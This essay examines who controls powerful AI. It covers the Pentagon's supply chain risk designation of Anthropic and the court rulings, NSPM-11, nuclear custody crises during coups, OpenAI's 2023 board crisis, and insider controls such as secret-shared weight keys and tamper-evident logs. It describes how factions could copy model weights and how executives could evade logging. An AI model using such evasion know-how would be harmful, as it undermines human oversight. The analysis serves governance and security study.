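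In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency might lawfully collect many separate records about Americans, and a model could combine them into a profile of each person. A promise to use the model only for lawful purposes would therefore not rule out mass surveillance.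 Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier having any say in the matter. Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were understandable but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over his department. This position has a serious democratic argument behind it. Congress makes the law and commanders answer to an elected president, while a company's chief executive answers to neither. A commander who relies on a model also needs to know that a dispute over a clause's meaning won't interrupt an operation.

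### The threat and the designation

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the DPA to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported the DPA threat on the day of the meeting, and the court later found Anthropic's account of the meeting undisputed.

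Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Lawfare noted that the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat by then. The Pentagon followed with formal notices in early March.

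The label was unusual because the government normally reserves it for companies tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting. The military also continued to use Claude, including in operations against Iran.

The two threats seem to contradict each other, since the DPA is for suppliers the country needs and the designation is for suppliers it should avoid. A defender of the Pentagon could say that a supplier can be both, because a department that depends heavily on one model has the most to lose if its maker refuses a task. That risk is a reason for the department to find another supplier, but it does not explain why a contractor that makes boots for the army should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

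### Two laws and two rulings

On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. It filed one case in the federal district court in San Francisco and the other directly in the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Rozenshtein, whose analysis of the DPA had appeared two weeks earlier.

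Judge Rita Lin, who also handled xAI's lawsuits over its former staff, heard the San Francisco case and issued a preliminary injunction for Anthropic on 26 March. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military procurement during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

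On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The Pentagon's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, which it produced after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. The memorandum relied heavily on the idea that Anthropic could reach into its model after delivery, an argument the government had since largely dropped. The government now conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind, and argued that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press.

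Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand, and exceeded its authority under the law it relied on. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example" of the company. They had also kept negotiating with it afterwards, which seemed inconsistent with a fear of sabotage. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

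On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in the San Francisco case concerned the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, whereas the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depended on Anthropic's actions, whatever its motives.

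Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The rulings are easier to reconcile if one separates what Anthropic could do to a delivered model from what it could build into the next one. The evidence before Lin was that Anthropic could do nothing to a model after delivery. The majority in Washington was more concerned with the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which could make a later version refuse an order. This is a real risk for a military customer, but every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could apply to any of them.

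For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. Lin's ruling against the wider measures also stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the decision turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

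The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, but that is a small sample for predicting a court's behaviour.

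Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, still defends the designation. According to Freedom Bunker, he told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that a supplier to weapons makers could hardly exclude such work. The disagreement he described is broader than the one in Lin's findings, where only two limits remained.

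By the five questions above, the dispute is a case of pressure. The Pentagon took no property and owed no compensation, although Anthropic told the court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The courts could review the measures only after the measures had begun. There is no evidence that Hegseth or Trump gained personally, but Lin's finding of retaliation is more troubling, because punishing a critic is not a public purpose.

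### What NSPM-11 requires

On 5 June 2026, while both lawsuits were under way, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells military and intelligence agencies how to buy and use AI. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade a system the agencies depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

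The clause goes beyond what a company is allowed to do and covers what it is able to do. A contract can forbid a developer from switching a model off, but the developer can still do so if it runs the model on its own servers. To satisfy the clause literally, an agency would need its own copy of the weights on machines the developer can't reach, or hardware with the same effect. More copies would mean more insiders, in this case soldiers, civil servants and defence contractors.

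The clause is less clear about usage limits like Anthropic's. A promise in a contract doesn't physically prevent anyone from using a model, so if Anthropic had no way of enforcing its two limits, it arguably didn't have the ability that the clause prohibits. A model trained to refuse certain tasks is closer to the wording. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* takes the broader view that agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use.

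As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly show "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The memorandum does not require a report to Congress. It provides for a classified annex and gives nobody a right to sue.

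The memorandum also ordered a roadmap within 90 days, by early September, for giving the agencies enough computing power. The roadmap should include new high-security AI data centres if Congress funds them. This section gives no power to take private chips, and agencies with their own data centres would have less need to requisition anyone else's. However, they could end up with both the weights and the compute, the combination that lets a small group do the most.

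"Willing" developers can get government help with security, including threat intelligence, joint testing, protection for data centres and personnel vetting. An intelligence agency may know things about an applicant that no employer could find out. But a developer that accepts the help gives officials some influence over who works near its weights.

### Whom the terms restrain

The ban on disabling systems protects the public from some kinds of private capture. Without it, a chief executive could threaten to shut down the army's logistics model during a war unless the government dropped an antitrust case against his company. He could also send out an update that made the model secretly loyal to him. The approval rule would help against such an update if the government's testers could detect the loyalty, but not if he had built it in before delivery.

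The same ban removes an obstacle to capture by officials. Suppose a president's staff wanted to use a military model to search for damaging facts about judges. A developer that could withdraw the model could stop them, or at least make them explain themselves. The developer's veto works like two-party authorisation, because misuse needs both a willing official and a company that goes along with it, whereas under NSPM-11 it needs only the official.

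The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", censorship and ideological bias, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. The Constitution and privacy laws still apply. However, the commanders and agency heads work for the president, and in the example they would be investigating his staff. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy organisation EPIC, calls the memorandum's commitment to civil liberties "lip service".

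A company's veto is also a poor safeguard. The company may use it for its own ends, give it up to win a contract, or lose the business to a less scrupulous competitor. Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article that Congress should set the limits and write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law. NSPM-11 makes private capture harder and official capture easier, and the second effect will be larger unless someone outside the executive can see how agencies use the models.

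### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration had started calling "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's Emil Michael among its leaders. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

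The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to study the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the government should play. It is also expected to examine how companies report hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* points out that the administration doesn't present the force as a conventional regulator.

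A presidential announcement cannot give a task force the power to requisition chips or weights. But its members run agencies that can investigate companies, impose sanctions and cancel contracts, so developers may find its advice hard to ignore. Michael, who called Anthropic a supply chain risk, will also help recommend how the government treats Anthropic and its competitors. Officials often have views about the companies they deal with, so this is not evidence of capture. But the task force does concentrate a lot of influence over the industry in a small group that answers to the president.

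### When companies buy the rules

Close dealings between companies and officials can also corrupt the state. *Seize the State, Seize the Day* (2000), a World Bank paper by Joel Hellman, Geraint Jones and Daniel Kaufmann about countries that had recently left communism, defines state capture as companies shaping laws, decrees and regulations through illicit private payments to officials. An AI company that paid a minister to write rules excluding its competitors from a chip subsidy would fit the definition. Bribing a customs officer to release a shipment of chips would be what the paper calls administrative corruption, because the rules would stay the same. The paper uses "influence" for shaping the rules without such payments.

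The evidence came from a 1999 survey of companies in 22 countries. Interviewers asked managers how much their business had been affected by others buying parliamentary votes, presidential decrees, court decisions and similar favours. Averaged over six such practices, the share who reported a significant effect was 41% in Azerbaijan, 32% in Russia and 7% in Hungary. Companies that engaged in capture did better than others only in countries where it was common, and their advantage hurt the business sector as a whole.

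The survey relied on managers' reports rather than records of bribes, and some managers may have been guessing or afraid to answer. It also measured only companies' capture of government, not government's control of companies. A president who can give companies orders has little need to sell them decrees. Belarus and Uzbekistan both had authoritarian governments with great power over business, yet their scores of 8% and 6% were among the lowest.

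AI developers could capture the state without breaking bribery laws. If an army can't operate without one company's model, officials will listen to that company about export rules and safety standards. In the paper's terms this is influence, and it may be harder to prevent than payments. NSPM-11's preference for several suppliers is a reasonable precaution against such influence. No comparable survey of AI companies and officials exists, so nobody knows how common influence or payments are in the industry.

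### DOGE and the Social Security records

A 2025 dispute over government databases raised similar questions about officials' access to data. Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on his first day back in office and ordered agencies to give it access to their unclassified records, as far as the law allowed. Musk, its best-known figure, was also running companies with large federal contracts, and critics feared he might benefit from the records its staff saw.

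Unions and a retirees' organisation sued the Social Security Administration, which holds Social Security numbers, earnings, bank details and some medical records. They argued that it had broken the Privacy Act by giving DOGE staff far more personal data than their work required. The Act allows agency employees to see records they need for their duties. The government replied that the DOGE staff were agency employees and needed these records to find fraud and modernise old systems.

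In March and April 2025, Judge Ellen Hollander sided with the unions and restricted DOGE's access to the data, describing the search for fraud as a "fishing expedition". On 6 June the Supreme Court suspended her order, with three justices dissenting, so DOGE staff could use the records while the case continued. It did not decide whether the access was lawful. Lower courts disagreed about similar access at other agencies. A New York judge ruled against the government's personnel office in June, but in August an appeals panel threw out an injunction covering three agencies.

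Later that August, Charles Borges, the agency's chief data officer, alleged that DOGE staff had copied records on more than 300 million people to a cloud system without proper oversight. The agency said the data were in a secure environment, cut off from the internet, and that it knew of no breach. The allegation concerned security and, even if correct, did not show that anyone had used the records for private ends.

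In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected some of its statements to the court. It disclosed that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server the agency had not approved, and that one staff member had signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states. The agency had referred the matter for possible violations of the law against political activity by federal employees. The agreement is much better evidence of a factional purpose than anything in the original lawsuit, since matching voters to Social Security records has little to do with finding benefit fraud. But it is evidence of a plan at most, because the agency said it had seen no evidence that its data had reached the group.

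## When rival factions contend for a strategic asset

Court orders and requisitions work only if people agree on who the government is. In a coup or civil conflict, two groups may both claim to be in charge, and the people looking after a strategic asset have to choose whose orders to obey. No armed factions have yet fought over an AI project, so the closest record comes from nuclear weapons. Sokolski and Tertrais's *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (2013), a collection of case studies, counts four states, out of nine that have built nuclear weapons, where a severe political crisis affected control of the weapons. No faction is known to have stolen one in these crises.

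Near misses are hard to interpret. Two of the book's contributors, Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, borrow the example of a pilot who avoids a collision. The incident can be evidence either that flying is dangerous or that the precautions work. They suggest asking how close the disaster came, whether a planned safeguard or good luck prevented it, and what the organisation changed afterwards. Sokolski adds in the preface that people who took part in the events may now have reasons to embellish or lie.

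### The bomb at Reggan

In April 1961, France had about 480,000 troops in Algeria, which it still ruled, and was preparing its fourth nuclear test at Reggan in the Algerian Sahara. President Charles de Gaulle had begun to speak of a sovereign Algerian state. On the night of 21 April, four generals led by Maurice Challe seized Algiers to stop him. *The Algiers Putsch* (Vaïsse, 2021) quotes their radio announcement that the army had "seized control of Algeria and the Sahara", an area that would have included the test site.

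General Jean Thiry, who ran the tests and reported to Paris, had charge of the device. But the base got its supplies from Algiers and answered to the army's Sahara commander, General Gustave Mentré, for territorial defence. By 23 April Mentré had sided with the rebels, and his headquarters was ordering every unit in the region, including the base, to obey Challe.

Tertrais reconstructs the next two days from memoirs, interviews and official documents. The scientists had postponed the test to 1 May because the device wasn't ready. De Gaulle learned of the coup early on 22 April and brought the test forward. By the next day, Thiry had an order to detonate on or after the 24th. Challe, a fellow air force general who knew Thiry well, telephoned him. According to Yves Rocard, a physicist in the programme, Challe asked him not to set off the bomb but to "keep it for us, it will always be useful".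 Thiry gave a vague answer.

He then waited a day. The wind forecast for the 24th was bad, though he may also have wanted to see which side would win. Some soldiers on the base openly sympathised with the rebels, so its commander kept the armoured units in the desert on the pretext of an exercise. The engineers urged Thiry to go ahead, partly because the heat was making their instruments unreliable. When they moved the device to the test tower about 50 kilometres away, the guarded convoy left empty and an engineer drove the most important part there in a small Citroën.

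At 3 a.m. on 25 April the base at Reggan cut its communications with Algiers. It detonated the device at 6.05, when nobody there knew that the generals had given up about four hours earlier. The explosion yielded roughly one kiloton, while the designers had expected between 6 and 18.

Historians disagree about why Paris moved the date. Donald Brennan, an American strategist, wrote in 1968 that France had exploded the device to keep it from the rebels. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist at RAND, talked to former French officials and dismissed the story as untrue in 2008. RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) describes his later book about the coup, which reopened the question. Tertrais thinks de Gaulle mainly wanted to show who was in charge, and three people who had worked with de Gaulle told a journalist the same. Thiry was more worried about capture, and went ahead despite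 a sandstorm that threatened the measurements. Tertrais's explanation fits the evidence best, because a president who feared losing the bomb within hours would have ordered its destruction at once.

The rebels could hardly have used the device as a weapon, because machinery in the tower carried out the final assembly and they would have had to design a new trigger to detonate it anywhere else. But they could have announced that they had the bomb and bargained with it. Tertrais concludes that the device was never really at risk. Pauly and Sagan are less reassured, because the outcome depended on one general who had seriously considered Challe's request.

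### China's nuclear bases in the Cultural Revolution

In 1966 Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution and urged young Red Guards to attack officials he considered disloyal to socialism. In the book's chapter on China, Mark Stokes describes how the conflict spread to the nuclear programme. That September, engineers at the 221 Factory in Qinghai province, a centre of weapons development, split into rival factions.

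In October the army's new missile force, the Second Artillery, fired a missile with a live 12-kiloton warhead over populated parts of China. Some observers thought the test was unauthorised. Nie Rongzhen, who led the weapons programme, later called it "a somewhat risky assignment", which sounds more like a test he had approved under pressure.

Early in 1967 several groups threatened the nuclear sites. Mao's nephew, Mao Yuanxin, and radicals from a military institute tried to occupy some of them under his leadership, but Nie had the group intercepted. Wang Enmao, the army commander in Xinjiang, threatened to seize the Lop Nor test base unless Mao restrained the Red Guards. Wang had troops in the region and could probably have taken the base, but he seems to have been more interested in bargaining with Mao than in getting a bomb. Different chapters of the book date his threat to December 1966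 and February 1967.

On 23 February soldiers killed 169 civilians when they stormed a newspaper office that radicals, including a faction from the 221 Factory, had occupied in Qinghai's capital. On 5 March Premier Zhou Enlai authorised martial law in the province and sent the army to take over the factory. By 17 June the situation was stable enough for China to test its first hydrogen bomb.

The central leadership kept control because enough of the army still obeyed it. The division of the arsenal also helped. The Second Artillery had the missiles and a separate organisation, 22 Base, looked after the warheads, so a faction that seized one would still have needed the other.

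By 1969 officers had begun moving the main warhead store to the mountains of Shaanxi province. They may have feared more unrest or a Soviet attack, or they may have been following a plan from 1958. Stokes argues that the turmoil shaped China's lasting practice of storing warheads centrally and apart from missiles. But he also writes that 22 Base had managed the warheads separately since 1964, two years before the Cultural Revolution began, so the turmoil may have reinforced an existing practice.

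### Three briefcases in Moscow

In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to stop President Mikhail Gorbachev from signing a new treaty between the Soviet republics. The plotters included the chairman of the KGB (the security service) and the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov. Gorbachev was on holiday in Crimea. Soldiers, sailors and airmen across the country physically held the nuclear weapons, and three portable consoles, called Chegets, connected the leadership to them. Gorbachev had one, Yazov another and the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseev, the third.

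According to Nikolai Sokov's chapter on the Soviet case, the KGB cut all communications to Gorbachev's house at 4.32 p.m. on 18 August. The officers who looked after his console were in a guest house about 100 metres away, but his bodyguards worked for the KGB and kept the officers away from him. The next day Yazov had the console flown to Moscow. Gorbachev regained control after about 73 hours.

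The Soviet designers had wanted the country to be able to retaliate even if an attack killed the president, so the other two consoles gained more powers if his stopped responding. This let the plotters take over much of his authority simply by isolating him. They could raise the alert level, and could authorise a launch if the early-warning system detected an attack. Sokov doesn't know whether they could have launched without such a warning, but Pauly and Sagan think it plausible.

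The plotters raised the alert for several hours on 19 August. A submarine commander later said that the Northern Fleet's missile submarines had been ready to fire from their bases. Sokov also cites a man who said he had been a navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk. He said that staff from a separate directorate, which kept the warheads, loaded them onto aircraft, while the aircrews received envelopes with arming codes and targets and had to be ready to take off within an hour of an order. Sokov takes this as proof that the plotters could bypass the head of the air force, who openly opposed them. But the story comes from a blog post published 20 years later, which is weak evidence for such an important claim. Tertrais writes in the book's introduction that the heads of the three strategic services cut the plotters off from the command system.

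Tertrais and Sokov also disagree about how much control of the nuclear weapons mattered. Tertrais calls it a central point of the coup, while Sokov considers it marginal to the struggle inside the country. The way the coup ended supports Sokov. The plotters needed troops to storm the Russian parliament in Moscow, and when the troops refused, controlling the weapons did not help the plotters change their minds.

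The answer to Pauly and Sagan's question about learning is mixed in this case. Taking over the console had required only the KGB chairman, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. The authorities soon moved the leaders' bodyguards, and later government communications, out of the KGB, but as far as Sokov knows, they left the launch system itself unchanged.

### Locks that need a code from elsewhere

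A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. Senior commanders keep the code elsewhere and release it only with an order to use the weapon, so a guard who turns against his government, or a thief who gets past him, can't immediately set it off. The United States developed these locks after a congressional committee looked at its nuclear weapons in Europe in 1960. According to Tertrais, the committee found that the protection against theft or unauthorised use was one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

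Pauly and Sagan point out that even the best locks only delay someone who wants to use the weapon or the material inside it. Commanders worry that a code may not reach them in a war. Peter Feaver, another contributor, describes a conflict between "always" being able to fire a weapon on a proper order and "never" firing one without it. Armed forces have tended to favour "always". In the early 1980s, about half of the American weapons in Europe still had old four-digit combination locks. Until 1977, the US Strategic Air Command reportedly used launch procedures for its long-range missiles that bypassed the normal codes.

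Ukraine tested the separation on a much larger scale after the Soviet Union broke up. In May 1992 the staff of two nuclear weapons stores at Ukrainian air bases swore allegiance to the new state. This gave Ukraine physical control of some warheads, but not the codes to arm them. Russian specialists thought Ukraine could gain operational control in nine months. A Ukrainian military study advised against keeping the weapons, because the country lacked the industry to maintain and replace them, and the long-range missiles could not hit targets as close as Moscow. The United States also insisted that Ukraine give them up, and it did so by 1996. The lack of codes probably would not have stopped a determined Ukraine for long, but it gave the governments time to negotiate.

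Separating possession of a weapon from the ability to use it protects a government best against guards, thieves and local commanders. It gives little protection against the people who hold the codes, and one of the plotters in Moscow had his own launch console.

### OpenAI's five days

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 was a contest inside an AI developer. A non-profit board controlled the company and had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors used that power to dismiss Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman of the board, and he resigned the same day.

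Many of those involved have since testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk accused them of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission, and that the case was tried in federal court in Oakland. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to RTÉ. Mira Murati, the technology chief who briefly replaced Altman, said in recorded testimony that he told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and that there had been "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. This disagreement bears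 much more on whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman than on why they were unable to uphold their decision.

Microsoft had less formal power over OpenAI than the board did, but more practical power. It had invested billions of dollars, supplied the computing power OpenAI ran on, and held a licence to OpenAI's technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified for two and a half hours, much of it about that weekend, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman Day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). Courthouse News reports that he could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons and thought the affair was "amateur city". He feared that OpenAI's staff would leave en masse. He reassured Microsoft's customers that their services would continue, and tried to hire Altman and Brockman to keep them from starting a new company or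 joining Google or Musk.

In a letter on Monday 20 November, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever, who had helped to remove him, also signed. The outcome was not obvious to those involved. Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) quotes a message shown to the jury from the period of Altman's absence. He had asked Murati whether things were going well or badly, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad".

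Altman returned five days after his dismissal, following the employees' protest, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Piedmont Exedra reports that one of them, Tasha McCauley, a director since 2018, resigned after his reinstatement. The board had legal authority throughout, and Altman's return needed its agreement, but it couldn't force employees to stay.

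The employees' threat to leave was probably the main reason the board gave in, and Microsoft's offer made that threat believable. Without the offer, the staff would have had to find money and chips and train new models. At Microsoft they could have kept working with much the same technology. But Microsoft's licence and computing cluster would have been worth far less to it without people who knew how to build the next model, and Nadella worked that weekend to keep them. Nobody has shown that Microsoft threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing power.

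The signatures are an unreliable measure of loyalty to Altman. Helen Toner, another of the directors who dismissed him, said in a 2024 podcast that staff had been led to believe the company would be destroyed unless he came back. Many also hoped to sell shares in a planned sale that the crisis had put in doubt.

There is no evidence that a director, an employee or Microsoft stole weights, code or data during those five days. The employees threatened to resign and Microsoft offered them jobs, both of which were legal.

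### Warheads and weights compared

| Case | Physical custody | Formal authority | What the challengers could do | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria, 1961 | General Thiry's staff at Reggan | De Gaulle | Cut supplies and give orders to local troops | Thiry obeyed Paris, and the coup collapsed |
| China, 1967 | Factory staff, the test base and 22 Base | Mao and the central leadership | Occupy a factory or base | Most of the army obeyed the centre |
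| Soviet Union, 1991 | Military units across the country | Gorbachev | Isolate him and raise the alert | Troops refused to storm the parliament |
| OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI's staff, on Microsoft's machines | The board | Leave for Microsoft | Most of the staff threatened to go |

Formal authority prevailed in the three nuclear cases because enough people kept obeying it, but it failed at OpenAI, where too few did. A contest over an AI project would differ from the nuclear crises in several ways. The differences described below are inferences, because no factions willing to break the law have fought over an AI project.

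Both sides in a dispute can have a copy of the same model, whereas only one side at a time can hold a particular warhead. De Gaulle could remove the device at Reggan from the contest by exploding it, but a developer that deleted its own weights would not affect a copy that a rival had already made. A faction might therefore copy the model on the first evening of a dispute, before anyone knew who would win.

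Egress limits would matter a great deal in those first hours. At 100 megabytes per second, someone could send out more than 40 copies of a one-terabyte model in five days, the length of Altman's absence. Under a cap of one gigabyte a day, only 0.5% of a single copy would have left. But the cap works only if the administrators who enforce it stay neutral, and either side could try to recruit them. Encryption has the same weakness. A copied file is useless without its key, like a warhead behind a permissive action link, but a faction that includes the keyholders can decrypt it.

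Data centres are much harder to take away than warheads. In January 1990, Soviet airmen evacuated nuclear weapons from an airfield near Baku, in Azerbaijan, where nationalists were fighting Soviet rule. An unnamed participant told Sokov that an aircraft had fired its cannon into the runway to scare off a crowd blocking take-off. No one could fly out a cluster of 100,000 chips. The side that controlled the surrounding territory could cut off the cluster's electricity within minutes, as the rebels in Algiers could have stopped supplies to Reggan. Running the cluster would be harder than cutting it off, because soldiers who seized the building would still need the technicians, the passwords and steady power.

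An owner can sometimes keep using a fixed site after losing the territory around it. A clause in the peace agreement allowed France to carry out 11 nuclear tests in Algeria after the country became independent in 1962, according to Jadaliyya's *An Atomic “Adventure” in Empire Algeria, April 1961*. The owner of a data centre abroad might negotiate similar terms, but would rely on the host to honour them.

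A cloud provider can stop a developer's work remotely by closing its account, a power that nobody had in the nuclear cases. If two groups both claimed to run the developer, the provider would have to decide which one's instructions to accept. It might be sued for choosing wrongly, and other customers might wonder whether it would do the same to them, so a cautious provider would probably wait for a court to decide. The provider also wouldn't automatically gain the right to use the model. Microsoft was in a stronger position than most providers because it had both the chips and a licence.

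In a dispute that lasted days, the side with most of the skilled staff and the provider's support would probably win, even against a board with a better legal claim. A government would have a better chance in a dispute that lasted several months, because it could compel the provider and the power company to cooperate, as long as its own officials agreed on whom to obey. A group that had nothing but a copy of the weights would probably lose the project but still have a working model. It could run the model on rented or stolen chips, but without a large cluster it would soon fall behind.

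This forecast relies heavily on the example of OpenAI's employees, who had another employer ready to take them and faced no threat of violence. Staff would have less influence in a country where soldiers could stop them from leaving, or at a developer whose AI could already do their work. Armed men could probably force an administrator to hand over a password, but they would find it much harder to make several hundred researchers do good work on the next model.

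## Limits on leaders and officials who can override security

Most of the controls described so far restrain people lower down in an organisation and depend on the people at the top, whether executives or officials running a state programme.

A chief executive who wants to use the newest model without its safety filters, on a server that keeps no logs, can grant himself an exception for a confidential project. He can also rewrite the policy so that he no longer needs an exception. Anthropic, for example, did not need any outsider's agreement to narrow its promise about insiders.

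A control that a leader can override is still useful if he has to override it openly, in front of people with some power over him, because doing so can hurt him politically. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused and left, and the next in line carried out the order, all in one evening. The public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned less than ten months later.

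### Splitting a key among five people

Threshold secret sharing splits a secret, such as the key that decrypts a weight file, into several shares. A set number of shares is enough to rebuild the key, and any fewer reveal nothing about it. In a 3-of-5 scheme, five people hold one share each and any three can recover the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

The method works because three points determine a parabola and two do not. Suppose the key is the number 12. A computer picks two more numbers at random, say 5 and 3, and forms

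f(x) = 12 + 5x + 3x².

All the arithmetic wraps round at 31, as a clock wraps round at 12, so 34 becomes 3. The five holders receive the values for x = 1 to 5, which are 20, 3, 23, 18 and 19. The first three holders can recover the key by calculating

3 × 20 − 3 × 3 + 23 = 74,

which is 12 after taking away two lots of 31. Any other three can do the same with different multipliers. If only the first two meet, they know that the key is 51 plus the third share. That share could be any number from 0 to 30, so the key could be too. A real key is one of about 10⁷⁷ possible numbers, which nobody can search.

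Suppose a request needs approval from three of five holders, and each holder independently has a 10% chance of agreeing to an improper one. The chance that at least three agree is about 0.9%. If each holder is unreachable 10% of the time, the chance that too few are available to approve a proper request is also about 0.9%. Requiring all five to approve would cut the chance of misuse to 0.001%, but at least one holder would be unreachable 41% of the time, and managers would soon demand a way round the rule.

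These figures depend on who holds the shares. If the chief executive has one share and a loyal deputy has another, he needs only one of the remaining three holders, and his chance of success rises to 27%. The shares are safer with holders whom no single person can dismiss, such as an independent director, an outside auditor, a public body and someone the staff have elected. The key must also be secret from the moment it is created. An executive whose own staff create it can keep a copy, although some methods let five machines produce the shares without any of them holding the whole key.

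Secret sharing protects the key to the weights, but a model that is already running no longer needs the key. Once three of the five holders have unlocked the weights, the weights remain in the machine's memory, and a chief executive with an account can use the model without asking the holders again. An unencrypted checkpoint stored elsewhere would also defeat the scheme. To restrict use, the holders would have to approve each start of the model, with the approval expiring after perhaps 24 hours. Confidential computing could enforce this if the signature that permits code to run also required three of the five holders. The holders would still have to judge whether each request was legitimate.

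### Logs that outsiders can check

A hash is a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes long, that a computer calculates from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so anyone who alters an entry has to recalculate the fingerprints in all later entries.

An executive who controls the server could do that in seconds. The developer therefore has to send the latest fingerprint, say every hour, to people the executive doesn't control. A rewritten log would then no longer match the fingerprints they hold. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs to catch organisations that issue false website certificates.

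Fingerprints are also useful because they reveal so little. Twenty-four a day total 768 bytes, and a spy would learn nothing from them about the company's research. A court or regulator could later demand the log itself and check it against the fingerprints.

A determined leader would probably work on a machine that does not write to the log. He could also have staff enter a false purpose, since a fingerprint proves only that nobody changed the entry afterwards. Or he could destroy the log, which would reveal that something had happened but not what. An encrypted copy stored outside the company, with the key split among five holders, would preserve the record if he did. Detecting unlogged work or false entries would require someone to compare the log with the power readings and the chips, and to ask about any gap.

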